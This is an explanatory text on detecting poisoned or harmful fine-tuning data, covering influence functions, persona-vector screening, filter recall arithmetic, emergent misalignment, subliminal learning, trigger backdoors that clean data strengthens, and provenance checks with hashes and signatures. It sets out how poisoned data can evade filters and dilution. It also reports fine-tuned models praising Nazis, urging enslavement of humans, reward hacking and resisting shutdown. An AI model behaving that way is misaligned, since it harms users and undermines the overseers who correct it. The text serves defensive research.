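Judges and outlier detectors look at the text. An influence function estimates what the text does to the model. It answers a narrow question: if one training example had counted slightly more, how would some behaviour of the trained model have changed? Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the standard formula:

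$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

Here z is the example, θ is the model's weights, and φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of a certain answer. The first factor measures how φ changes with each weight. The last factor is the gradient of the loss L, which measures how the loss on the example changes with each weight. The middle factor is the inverse of H, a matrix that describes how the combined gradient of all the examples changes near the trained weights. For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to compute, so researchers use an approximation.

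Influence functions require a trained model and a specific behaviour to measure, so they are well suited to finding the cause of a problem somebody has already noticed. To use them for screening, a developer has to train on the suspect data first and then guess which behaviour to measure.

Li tried to avoid the guess with a test based on negation. Reversing the sentiment of a text, for instance by putting a negative phrase in front of it, should reverse the influence of a normal example. A poisoned example that ties a name to a positive label should keep its influence. Li flagged the examples whose influence was strong and did not reverse.

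The method flagged 653 of the 50,000 examples. Only 23 of these were poisoned, which is 3.5% of the flagged examples and 2.3% of the 1,000 poisoned examples in the set. A random selection of 653 would have included about 13. Yet after Li removed the 653 and trained again, the model's ratings on the affected tasks returned nearly to those of a model trained on clean data, even though 977 poisoned examples remained. In the mathematics set, 15 of the top 100 examples were poisoned. Removing those 100 stopped the model from producing the planted sentence and did not reduce its accuracy.

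If this held in general, a filter would not need high recall, because it would only have to catch the few poisoned examples that cause most of the harm. But there are reasons to doubt it. For the sentiment set, Li measured influence on the 100 test sentences with the highest concentration of trigger words, which a real defender would not know. The poisoning was also weak, raising the overall share of positive ratings only from 62.1% to 64.4%, so there was little to undo. Removing 653 random examples and retraining would show how much of the recovery was due to the method. The mathematics result is stronger evidence because Li used ordinary test questions, but it comes from one small model and a very crude backdoor.

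Influence functions can also respond to the wrong part of a text. Kowal and colleagues asked which training examples had led a model to give violent advice about revenge. The model's answer happened to mention identity checks and freedom of speech, and the standard method pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the team measured influence on a direction inside the model that represents malice, instead of on the answer's wording, the method pointed to data about conspiracy theories and crime.

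### Screening with the model's own activations

As a model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. Many character traits correspond to a direction in these numbers. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced an easy way to find these directions, which they call persona vectors. A developer needs only a plain-language description of a trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Software collects responses that show the trait and responses that do not, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other to get the persona vector.

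To screen an example, the software measures how far its response lies in that direction compared with the response the model would have written itself:

$$s(x, y) = v \cdot \left[\,a(x, y) - a(x, y')\,\right]$$

In this formula, v is the persona vector, x the prompt, y the response in the training example, y′ the model's own response, and a the activations. A high score means that training on the example would shift the model towards the trait. Leaving out the second term makes the calculation faster, because the model doesn't have to generate its own responses. But it may also flag examples that resemble what the model already does, and training on those would change little.

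This requires no training run, and it is much faster than influence functions. Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 examples. The shortcut took 57 seconds, the full formula 142 seconds and influence functions 1,161 seconds, not counting the time needed to prepare the matrix. At those speeds, a million examples would take 16 hours, 39 hours and 13 days respectively, and several machines could share the work.

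The team tested accuracy on four sets in which half the examples were bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to mathematics problems. For each method, they removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another model rate how malicious its answers were. Persona vectors worked about as well as influence functions, or better, on the opinions and the medical advice. They sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, because wrong solutions do not resemble malice even when training on them makes a model more malicious.

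A test on real data was more encouraging. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on English conversations from OpenAssistant, roughly 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Its score on a conversation benchmark rose from 38 to 67, but its malice score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they trained instead on the 5% of conversations that the shortcut rated safest, the benchmark score was again 67 and the malice score was 0.8.

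Two newer methods extend the idea. The first, *DataShield* (2026), scores examples using a direction for compliance, the tendency to go along with a request. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples with the highest scores made two models much more likely to obey harmful requests, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 with the lowest scores preserved their safety. To save time, *DataShield* estimates the model's own response from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

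The other method does not require the developer to name a trait. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied preference data, which pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. They used a tool that splits activations into many features, each roughly matching a concept, and looked for features that were significantly more common in one group of responses than in the other. In Dolci, a widely used public dataset, they found sycophancy, and they also found that training on the preferences weakened the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

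A person still has to review the list of concepts and decide which are unwanted. The method also needs two responses to compare, and ordinary fine-tuning examples have only one. Even after an unwanted lesson is found, it can still be hard to remove. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the data. For broad traits, which are spread through the whole text, deleting the words that expressed the trait was less reliable than adjusting the training itself.

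### What recall and false positives do to the result

Two numbers determine what a filter achieves. One is its recall, *r*. The other is its false-positive rate, *f*, the share of good examples that it wrongly flags. In a set of *N* examples with *k* poisoned ones, the filter flags

$$rk + f(N - k)$$

examples, and *rk* of these are poisoned. Take again the set of a million with 250 poisoned examples, and a filter with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags about 10,250 examples, of which only 2.4% are poisoned. Nearly everything it flags is innocent, simply because there are so many more good examples than bad ones.

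This is still close to success, because the organisation can discard all 10,250 flagged examples without reading them. It loses 1% of the data, and only two or three poisoned examples remain. With a recall of 50%, the same step leaves 125.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Examples flagged | Poisoned share of those flagged | Poisoned examples left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 10,250 | 2.4% | 2 or 3 |
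| 99% | 10% | 100,200 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 |
| 50% | 1% | 10,100 | 1.2% | 125 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,100 | 11% | 125 |
| 10% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.25% | 225 |
| 2.3% | 1.3% | 13,000 | 0.04% | 244 |

The last row uses the rates from Li's sentiment test. In the rows with 50% recall, a lower false-positive rate saves good data, but the filter still misses 125 poisoned examples. Whether 125 are enough for a backdoor depends on the behaviour and the model, but Bowen and colleagues shifted their models' political slant with fewer.

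Most filters give each example a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which examples are discarded. Lowering the threshold catches more bad examples but also discards more good ones. An organisation with plenty of data should therefore set it low and accept the loss. The OpenAssistant result suggests that this loss can be very large before a model's general ability suffers, and *ZGCM-1* likewise reports that the quality of fine-tuning data matters more than its volume.

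### What filters remove by mistake

False positives tend to be good examples that resemble bad ones, which makes the waste more harmful than losing good examples at random. Safety training is the clearest case. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by pairing such requests with refusals, so these examples are full of the words and topics that a filter for harmful content is built to detect. About 12% of the Tülu 3 set, or 111,000 examples, belongs to its safety category. If a filter wrongly removed 1% of the set, all of it from that category, the safety data would shrink by more than 8%, and the overall false-positive rate would not show this. A cruder filter that deleted every example mentioning weapons or drugs could remove most of the refusals and leave the model less safe than if the data had not been filtered.

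The developers of ZGCM-1 handle refusals separately for this reason. They filter out refusals of harmless requests and keep the ones that safety requires.

Specialist data raise the same difficulty. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* classifies 36.4% of its prompts as offensive, meaning they are about attacking a system, as professional testers do with the owner's permission. A general filter for harmful content would remove much of what makes the collection useful.

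A filter can damage a model even when it removes something that seems trivial. When Li deleted every person's name from the training sentences, which would have removed the trigger, the model no longer classified anything as positive.

Benchmarks may not reveal these losses. A conversation test would hardly show that a model had lost its Polish letter-writing conventions, which PLLuM learned from fewer than 100 e-mails. Before deleting flagged examples, an organisation should count them by source and by category. If one category makes up a far larger share of the flagged examples than of the whole set, somebody should read a sample from it.

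### What screening does well

Screening is worth doing on every dataset, even with mediocre filters. Screening a million examples costs a few hundred dollars, and an organisation can repeat it whenever the data change or somebody discovers a new kind of bad example. Software applies the same checks to every example, including the hard ones. It finds truncated answers, repeated text, leaked personal details and many wrong answers, all of which are far more common than poisoned examples.

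Screening also stops careless attackers. A competent judge model will usually catch a poisoned example that contains open abuse or obvious nonsense, and a duplicate filter will catch a thousand copies of one sentence. That leaves only attackers with the skill and patience to write examples that look normal.

Filters also let human reviewers find poisoned examples with much less reading. Reviewers who read random examples need about 11,900 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned ones. Poisoned examples are more concentrated among flagged examples, by a factor of roughly *r*/*f*. With a recall (*r*) of just 10% and a false-positive rate (*f*) of 1%, that factor is ten. Reviewers then need to read only about 1,130 flagged examples for the same 95% chance, which takes 83 hours instead of 880. This assumes that they recognise a poisoned example when they read it.

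A filter that leaves 225 poisoned examples in place is nearly useless for cleaning the set, but it can thus still be good at revealing that the set has been attacked. The organisation can then look for the source. If it deletes flagged examples automatically, nobody learns of the attack, so it is better to read some of them first.

### Recall against unknown poison

An organisation can measure a filter's recall with planted examples, as it can for human reviewers, and software can process thousands of them in an hour. But the result again applies only to the kinds of bad example the organisation planted, and recall varies a great deal between kinds. The shortcut version of persona vectors worked well on bad medical advice but sometimes found none of the mathematics mistakes. In another test, Chen and colleagues had language models pick out flattering business advice and deliberately poor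 code. The models tended to miss the poor code, and the forecasts only partly corrected this.

Past attacks are also an unreliable guide to future ones, because an attacker who knows which filters are common will avoid what they catch. In October 2026, Anthropic's stress test *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, found that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

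If a dataset contains *k* poisoned examples and a filter catches a fraction *r* of them, *k*(1 − *r*) remain after screening. For an unfamiliar attack, the organisation knows neither *k* nor *r*. If the filter flags nothing, the set may be clean, or the filter may have missed every poisoned example.

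## Why data that passes review can still change a model

A dataset can also pass every check because none of its examples is bad on its own. In a 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Zershaaneh Qureshi and the AI researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on harmless personal tastes that matched Adolf Hitler's, such as a favourite soup or composer. After training, the model began to identify as him. Many people like the same composer, so a reviewer would have no reason to object to any single example. According to the podcast's summary, the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

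The newspaper's slanted archive is similar, but an editor could see the slant by comparing the articles. In many recent experiments, even people who had read the whole training set would not have expected how it would change the model. Researchers call this a side effect, meaning a change in behaviour outside the subject of the training data.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The best-known side effect is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

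The fine-tuned model also changed on subjects unrelated to code. The team asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers. About 20% were misaligned (here, harmful or hostile to people), while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Some of the misaligned answers called for AI to enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The figure was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

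A reviewer with security training could have rejected all 6,000 examples. One who accepted them as sloppy code would have expected the fine-tuned model to write sloppy code, but nothing in the examples would have suggested that it would also express admiration for the Nazis.

In a control experiment, the team trained another model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for instance to teach people about security. That model did not become broadly misaligned. A filter that scored only the code would have given both datasets the same rating. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers, which is helpful when the user has asked for insecure code and malicious when it is slipped in without their knowledge.

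The misaligned model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so an organisation that tested only refusals would have seen little wrong. Misaligned answers also became more common when the team asked for answers in the form of Python code, even in models that had seemed unaffected.

Other teams have since produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. A likely explanation is that the same internal features drive many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on insecure code strengthens a feature that one team calls a "toxic persona", which then becomes active on other subjects. Suppressing such features during training can greatly reduce the misalignment, which supports this explanation. But developers cannot yet use it to predict which datasets will cause misalignment.

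The effect varies with the model and the data. Betley and colleagues found almost none of it in weaker models. Most of the datasets came at least partly from language models, and when one team used wrong answers written by people, the misaligned model also tended to be incoherent. A study that mixed insecure code with good examples found that the effect required at least 75% of the examples to be insecure, a far larger share than a few hundred insecure programs in a set of a million.

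### Traits that pass through number lists

A security hole is visible in the text, but in subliminal learning a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, using pairs of models, a teacher and a student. They told the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue 30,000 lists of numbers. They discarded responses in the wrong format, kept 10,000 of the rest, and fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on them.

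This student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a teacher told to love a different animal, or given no such instruction, did not have this effect.

Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher in this test was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and the team also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data. The student still gave misaligned answers to neutral prompts like "hey I feel bored" almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

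Few organisations fine-tune on random numbers, so the team repeated the test with written solutions to school mathematics problems. They discarded every solution that had a wrong answer or that a language-model judge found even slightly suspicious, which removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions. The student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers, some of which recommended murder, about 8% of the time. A developer would normally consider this filtering careful.

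Cloud and colleagues also tried to find the traits in the data. They read the most common responses and asked language models to classify them. They put the examples in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, to see whether its preferences changed. None of these methods reliably revealed a trait. Their first announcement, *Subliminal Learning* (2025), suggests that filtering may be insufficient "even in principle", because the signal seems to lie in subtle statistical patterns rather than in the text's meaning.

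In these experiments, the trait passed reliably only when the teacher and student had started from the same model. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably affect Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The trait did pass in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, apparently because OpenAI built both from the same starting point.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that both models start with the same weights, and that the teacher has since moved a small step Δ away from them, towards loving owls. On any input, its outputs now differ from the original model's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's direction, multiply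 the two:

$$\Delta^{\top} J^{\top} J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves at least partly towards the teacher unless the product is exactly zero, which is rare. This is true whether the inputs are essays about owls or lists of numbers, although the size of the movement can differ. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its *J* is different and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, which also covers only a single small step. It explains why a trait can pass to the student, but not how strongly the trait will pass over a long training run.

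A developer meets the condition when it uses a model to write training data for that model's next version. A developer that fine-tunes Meta's Llama on answers from Qwen does not, and is probably safer. But Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* poisoned data that survived eleven data-level defences and influenced models from a different family than the model that wrote it.

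### Clean data that makes the poison work

The experiments with 250 poisoned documents suggested that adding plenty of good data often does not cancel the effect of a few bad examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the good data makes the poisoned examples work.

Researchers instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 responses that contained only a list in the right format, such as one beginning 753, 918, 426. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists, without the German instruction, and asked it ordinary questions such as "Tell me a short story." The fine-tuned copy never answered in German, even when the user was called Michael.

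Next they added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A student trained on this mixture answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

Longer training does not explain the difference. When the team trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture had taken, they got no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones produced a German rate of at most 4.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and fell to zero when all were. A second set of runs peaked at 46.0%, so the exact height of the peak is uncertain. When the team removed names from all the examples, the German disappeared in each of the nine settings they tried.

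These lists are a case of subliminal learning, but the same thing happened in three experiments that are not.

| Experiment | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacking | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
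| Handwritten digits | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the bird experiment, a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird, and the response is an outdated name from an 1838 book. Earlier work had found that training on such names can make GPT-4.1 talk as if it lived in the 19th century. On Qwen3-8B, 600 of these examples had little effect. After Clarke and colleagues added 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names, the model took on the old-fashioned persona in 71.9% of its answers to Michael. That figure is probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers from related runs that the judge had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% clearly were.

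Reward hacking means satisfying the stated test without doing the task properly. Developers who have to train on examples of reward hacking sometimes add an "inoculation prompt", an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour, hoping the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 such examples with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the model before fine-tuning. When they replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own ordinary answers under a normal prompt, leaving only 194 bad examples, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but was 4.5% under the normal prompt.

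In the digit experiment, the team fine-tuned a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label 7, together with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. It then classified 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data matters more than the amount. These examples would not pass review, because anybody would notice a 3 labelled as a 7, but they show that the effect is general enough to occur in a model that doesn't process language.

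### Why contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Every poisoned list answers a number task from a user called Michael, and either feature could account for the hidden German signal. If the student associates the signal with number tasks, it doesn't switch to German in ordinary conversation, but if it associates the signal with the name, it answers Michael in German whatever the task.

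Training favours small changes to the model. A model represents the task much more strongly than a single name, so tying the trait to the task requires a smaller change. Suppose that attributing the whole trait to the task costs 50 units, that attributing it to the name costs 1,500, and that each cost grows with the square of the share. The cheapest split gives the name

$$\frac{50}{50 + 1{,}500} \approx 3\%$$

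of the trait, and the student shows almost nothing in conversation.

Adding 1,000 clean lists raises the penalty for attributing the trait to the number task from 50 to 1,050, because each list shows the task without the trait and adds one unit. The split with the lowest total penalty then attributes 1,050/2,550 of the trait, or 41%, to the name. With 100,000 clean lists, the name's share is more than 98%.

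This assumes an unlimited supply of poisoned examples. The full formula takes their number into account:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

L is the share of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger. The two costs are *a* for the task and *c* for the trigger, *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, and *n*ᶜ is the number of clean ones. The value *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives these results:

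| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity *q* | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | none | – | 3% |
| 100,000 | none | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 250 | 100,000 | 1 | 14% |

The 76% is close to the measured 72.0%, but this means little because Clarke and colleagues chose the two costs for illustration and L is not a percentage of answers. The pattern of results is better evidence. Poisoned lists had almost no effect on their own, however many there were, or when mixed with general instructions instead of clean lists. When mixed with 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, but 500 made the model produce German 18.0% of the time.

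Measurements of the models' activations are also consistent with this. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the name Michael shifted the activations slightly towards German, but too little to affect the answers. The shift was six times as large in the student trained on the mixture.

The regression doesn't explain everything. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, learned to answer Michael in German from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000 of them, and with 200,000 it did so every time. The regression predicts a rate of 3% in both cases. It also doesn't include the choice of optimiser, the procedure that uses errors to update the weights, but Gemma didn't answer in German when the team trained it with a simpler one.

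### What a trial on one batch can miss

These results show that testing a new batch of data on a trial model, though a sensible precaution, can fail. Suppose an organisation buys 5,000 examples from a new supplier, fine-tunes a trial model on them, tests it thoroughly and finds no backdoor. In the German experiment, the trial model would indeed have had none, but the same batch would have created one once the organisation added it to 100,000 similar examples from elsewhere. To find it, the organisation would have to train on the whole mixture and then happen to test with the name Michael.

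Good data protects against some bad data. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, 19% to 25% of its answers were misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary examples reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the level of the original model. This agrees with the study in which insecure code had to make up 75% of the training data to cause misalignment.

A trigger removes much of the protection that dilution gives. The team put a meaningless tag in the instructions of 6,000 risky examples and mixed them with the same 30,000 ordinary ones. About 40% of the model's answers were misaligned when the tag was present, compared with at most 3.6% when it was absent. This mix had four times as many risky examples as the earlier one, but 1,500 with a different trigger, an instruction to be evil, produced an even higher rate. An organisation that relied on dilution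 would have made the problem harder to find without the trigger.

A trigger can arise by accident. If all the examples from one supplier share a template that no other source uses, the template can act as a trigger, as the name Michael did. Similarly, if a developer trains one model on the answers of several specialised ones, and the model that wrote the legal answers has an undesirable behaviour, the new model might show it only on legal questions. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source before mixing the data, but they have not tested this.

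### How far the results apply to real datasets

Most of the evidence comes from data that researchers built for their experiments. Much of it also comes from overlapping teams, since Evans, the researcher in the podcast, co-wrote the studies by Betley, Cloud and Clarke and their colleagues. Others have reproduced emergent misalignment with different data and models. There are also real cases, such as the business-skills data that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* likewise reports that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training.

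The experiments often use a high share of bad data. In the owl experiment, every example came from the teacher that loved owls. In another study, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost stopped the trait from passing. In the main German experiment, nearly 5% of the lists were poisoned. The smallest number of poisoned lists that worked was 500 among 100,000 clean ones, or about 0.5%, which is twenty times the share in the example of 250 in a million.

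Enough clean data can also weaken the German effect. A model processes its examples in batches and updates its weights after each batch. With 500 poisoned lists, the German largely disappeared when the team added enough clean lists that the average batch of 128 contained well under one poisoned example. A small share of poisoned examples in a very large dataset may therefore fail to produce the effect. But a large dataset does not prevent it on its own. In runs that saw 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists just once each, the German rate reached 84.0%.

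Clarke and colleagues used language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Cloud and colleagues did find subliminal learning in GPT-4.1, but found it less consistently in the open models they tried. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, passed on a preference for cats and eagles but not for kangaroos or leopards, and nobody knows why.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. If this is right, organisations that train all the weights face less risk. Clarke and colleagues found evidence against it, because Gemma learned to answer Michael in German in all nine runs that trained the whole model. In six of these runs, it later stopped and did not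 start again, while all nine comparable LoRA runs kept the behaviour. The team used different learning rates for the two methods, so the comparison is not exact. Many organisations use LoRA because it is cheaper, so the effect would matter to them either way.

### Predicting side effects from the data

If a dataset's side effects follow from its contents, somebody might learn to predict them. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and language models can make these predictions. They published 6,575 small datasets, typically of about 150 examples. Each dataset makes one of eight behaviours more common, such as threatening the user or resisting being shut down. Many of the datasets look like ordinary fine-tuning data.

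One dataset contains everyday questions, such as what to cook with a rotisserie chicken, what to use instead of cumin, and why we carry the one in addition. A small model trained on it told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine, "You can definitely drive home". The same answer then advised against driving for the next 24 hours, so it was inconsistent as well as dangerous.

For the test, 25 machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours each dataset had produced. They saw ten examples at first, could open the rest, and typically spent 2.6 minutes on a dataset. The team excluded four people who missed an obvious case, which left 168 predictions about 64 datasets. Most of the datasets had produced more than one behaviour, and the team accepted any of them as correct, so a random guess would be right 50% of the time. The researchers were right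 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same datasets, was right 86%.

| | Any behaviour the dataset produced | Only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The 86% score overstates GPT-5.6 Sol's skill. When it did not name the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the trained model would resist being shut down, which was often correct because 67% of the datasets had that effect. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading any examples, would have scored about 67%, which is higher than the researchers scored. The 57% score is stronger evidence of skill, because giving the same answer every time would have scored only 12.5% on that measure.

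Some of the errors may not be the forecasters' fault, because many of the effects are weak. When the team retrained a model on each of 540 datasets from an extended version of the collection, only 66% reproduced their intended behaviour by a strict standard. Nobody can reliably predict an effect that appears in some training runs but not others. The least predictable effects also depended more on which model was trained. Of the effects that three language models had all failed to predict, 53% appeared in all five of the other models that the team tried, compared with 84% of the effects that the language models had predicted correctly.

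Machine prediction is not yet a working check. In the test, the forecaster was told that every dataset had some effect and chose from eight possible answers. An organisation with a new dataset has neither piece of information. The study included no harmless datasets, so the false-positive rate is unknown. In a study by Chen and colleagues that included cases without a clear effect, unaided models did only slightly better than guessing. The task is harder without a list of answers. Claude Opus 4.8 made four guesses about each dataset in the collection, and its best guess fully matched the intended effect for 19% of them and partly matched it for another 37%.

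Forecasts could still guide testing. False positives would matter less here than if the organisation used forecasts to reject data, because they would lead only to unnecessary tests. A model could read samples from each source, list the behaviours that training might produce, and note any name, template or instruction that appears in only one source. Testers would then know what to look for and which possible triggers to include. GPT-5.6 Sol named the intended behaviour far more often than the researchers did, so it would probably write a better list than a specialist working for a few minutes.

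Larger models alone may not improve these lists much. On some groups of datasets, cheaper versions of GPT-5.6 predicted the effect more accurately than Sol. Ye and colleagues hope to use their collection to train models specifically to predict such effects.

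## Recording where the data came from

Reading, screening and forecasting all depend on judging the content of the examples. The alternative is to control who can add examples and to record each one's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has changed it since. Pharmacists similarly rely on licensed suppliers and batch numbers instead of testing every tablet. This approach doesn't require anyone to recognise a bad example, but someone still has to decide which sources to trust.

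*AI Data Security* (2025) sets out most of the procedure. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

### Sources, owners and permissions

The organisation first makes an inventory of its sources, noting for each one the supplier or web address, the date and version, the number of examples, and who or what wrote them. The Tülu 3 mixture would need more than 20 entries for its prompts alone, and some of those entries would cover collections with many contributors.

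Dataset publishers often leave out much simpler facts, such as the licence. *Your Fine-Tuning Corpus Is a Codebase. Stop Shipping It Through a Bucket*, Pan's blog post for software engineers, cites a 2024 audit of 1,858 widely used fine-tuning datasets. The audit found licence information missing more than 70% of the time, and error rates above 50% in the licence categories. A publisher who hasn't recorded the licence is unlikely to have recorded who wrote each example.

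Every batch also needs a named owner. Pan notes that software companies usually require a second person to approve each code change and can look up who wrote any line. At the same companies, an employee may be able to add a file of training examples to shared storage without review. Pan would apply the rules for code to data. Each batch would have an author, a written reason and an approver, and people who write or label examples could not add them to the training set themselves. A dishonest contractor would then need an accomplice or a careless approver. Pan expects these rules to add little delay but gives no measurements.

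Finally, the organisation keeps old versions. The NSA recommends storing each changed example as a new entry, with a note of the change, in a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. The organisation may still have to delete material that is no longer relevant.

### Hashes and signatures

Permissions fail if somebody steals a password or an administrator is dishonest, so the organisation also needs a way to detect changes. It can use a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so two different files will practically never share one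 by chance. Nobody knows how to alter a file without changing its hash.

Hashing also takes very little compute. The OLMo 2 set is perhaps five gigabytes of text, which an ordinary computer can hash in under a minute. A single hash for a batch shows that something has changed but not what, so it makes sense to store one for each example as well. At 32 bytes each, a million hashes take up 32 megabytes.

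Someone who can alter a batch may also be able to replace the hash on file. A digital signature prevents this. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash of the batch is 4, the signature is

$$4^{7} \bmod 33 = 16$$

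where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. To check it, anyone can use the public key to compute

$$16^{3} \bmod 33 = 4$$

which matches the hash. If somebody changes the batch so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. The correct signature would now be 14, but computing it takes the private key. In this toy version, anybody could work out the private key from the factors of 33, which are 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor with today's computers. A large quantum computer could, so the NSA recommends newer methods designed to resist one. It also wants everyone who revises the data to sign their own revision.

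### When somebody alters an approved batch

Suppose that a company buys 5,000 customer-service examples. Ana owns the batch and Ben approves it. The ledger might look like this, with invented hashes:

| Date | Event | Person | Hash begins with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Batch arrives from the supplier | Ana | 91c4 |
| 5 March | Ana corrects 12 wrong prices | Ana | e07b |
| 6 March | Ben approves and signs the batch | Ben | e07b |
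| 20 March | Software checks the batch before training | – | 3da8 |

On 14 March, an intruder with a stolen password replaced 250 of the responses, so the hash on 20 March differs from the one Ben signed. In this situation, the NSA advises aborting the training run and auditing the whole database. The company compares the hashes of the individual examples, finds the 250 that have changed, and restores the version of 6 March. If it logs access to the file, it can also see whose password the intruder used.

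The check found the 250 responses without anyone having to work out what was wrong with them, and it would have worked equally well if they had looked perfect. Its recall for this kind of tampering is effectively 100%, higher than any filter for unknown poison can achieve.

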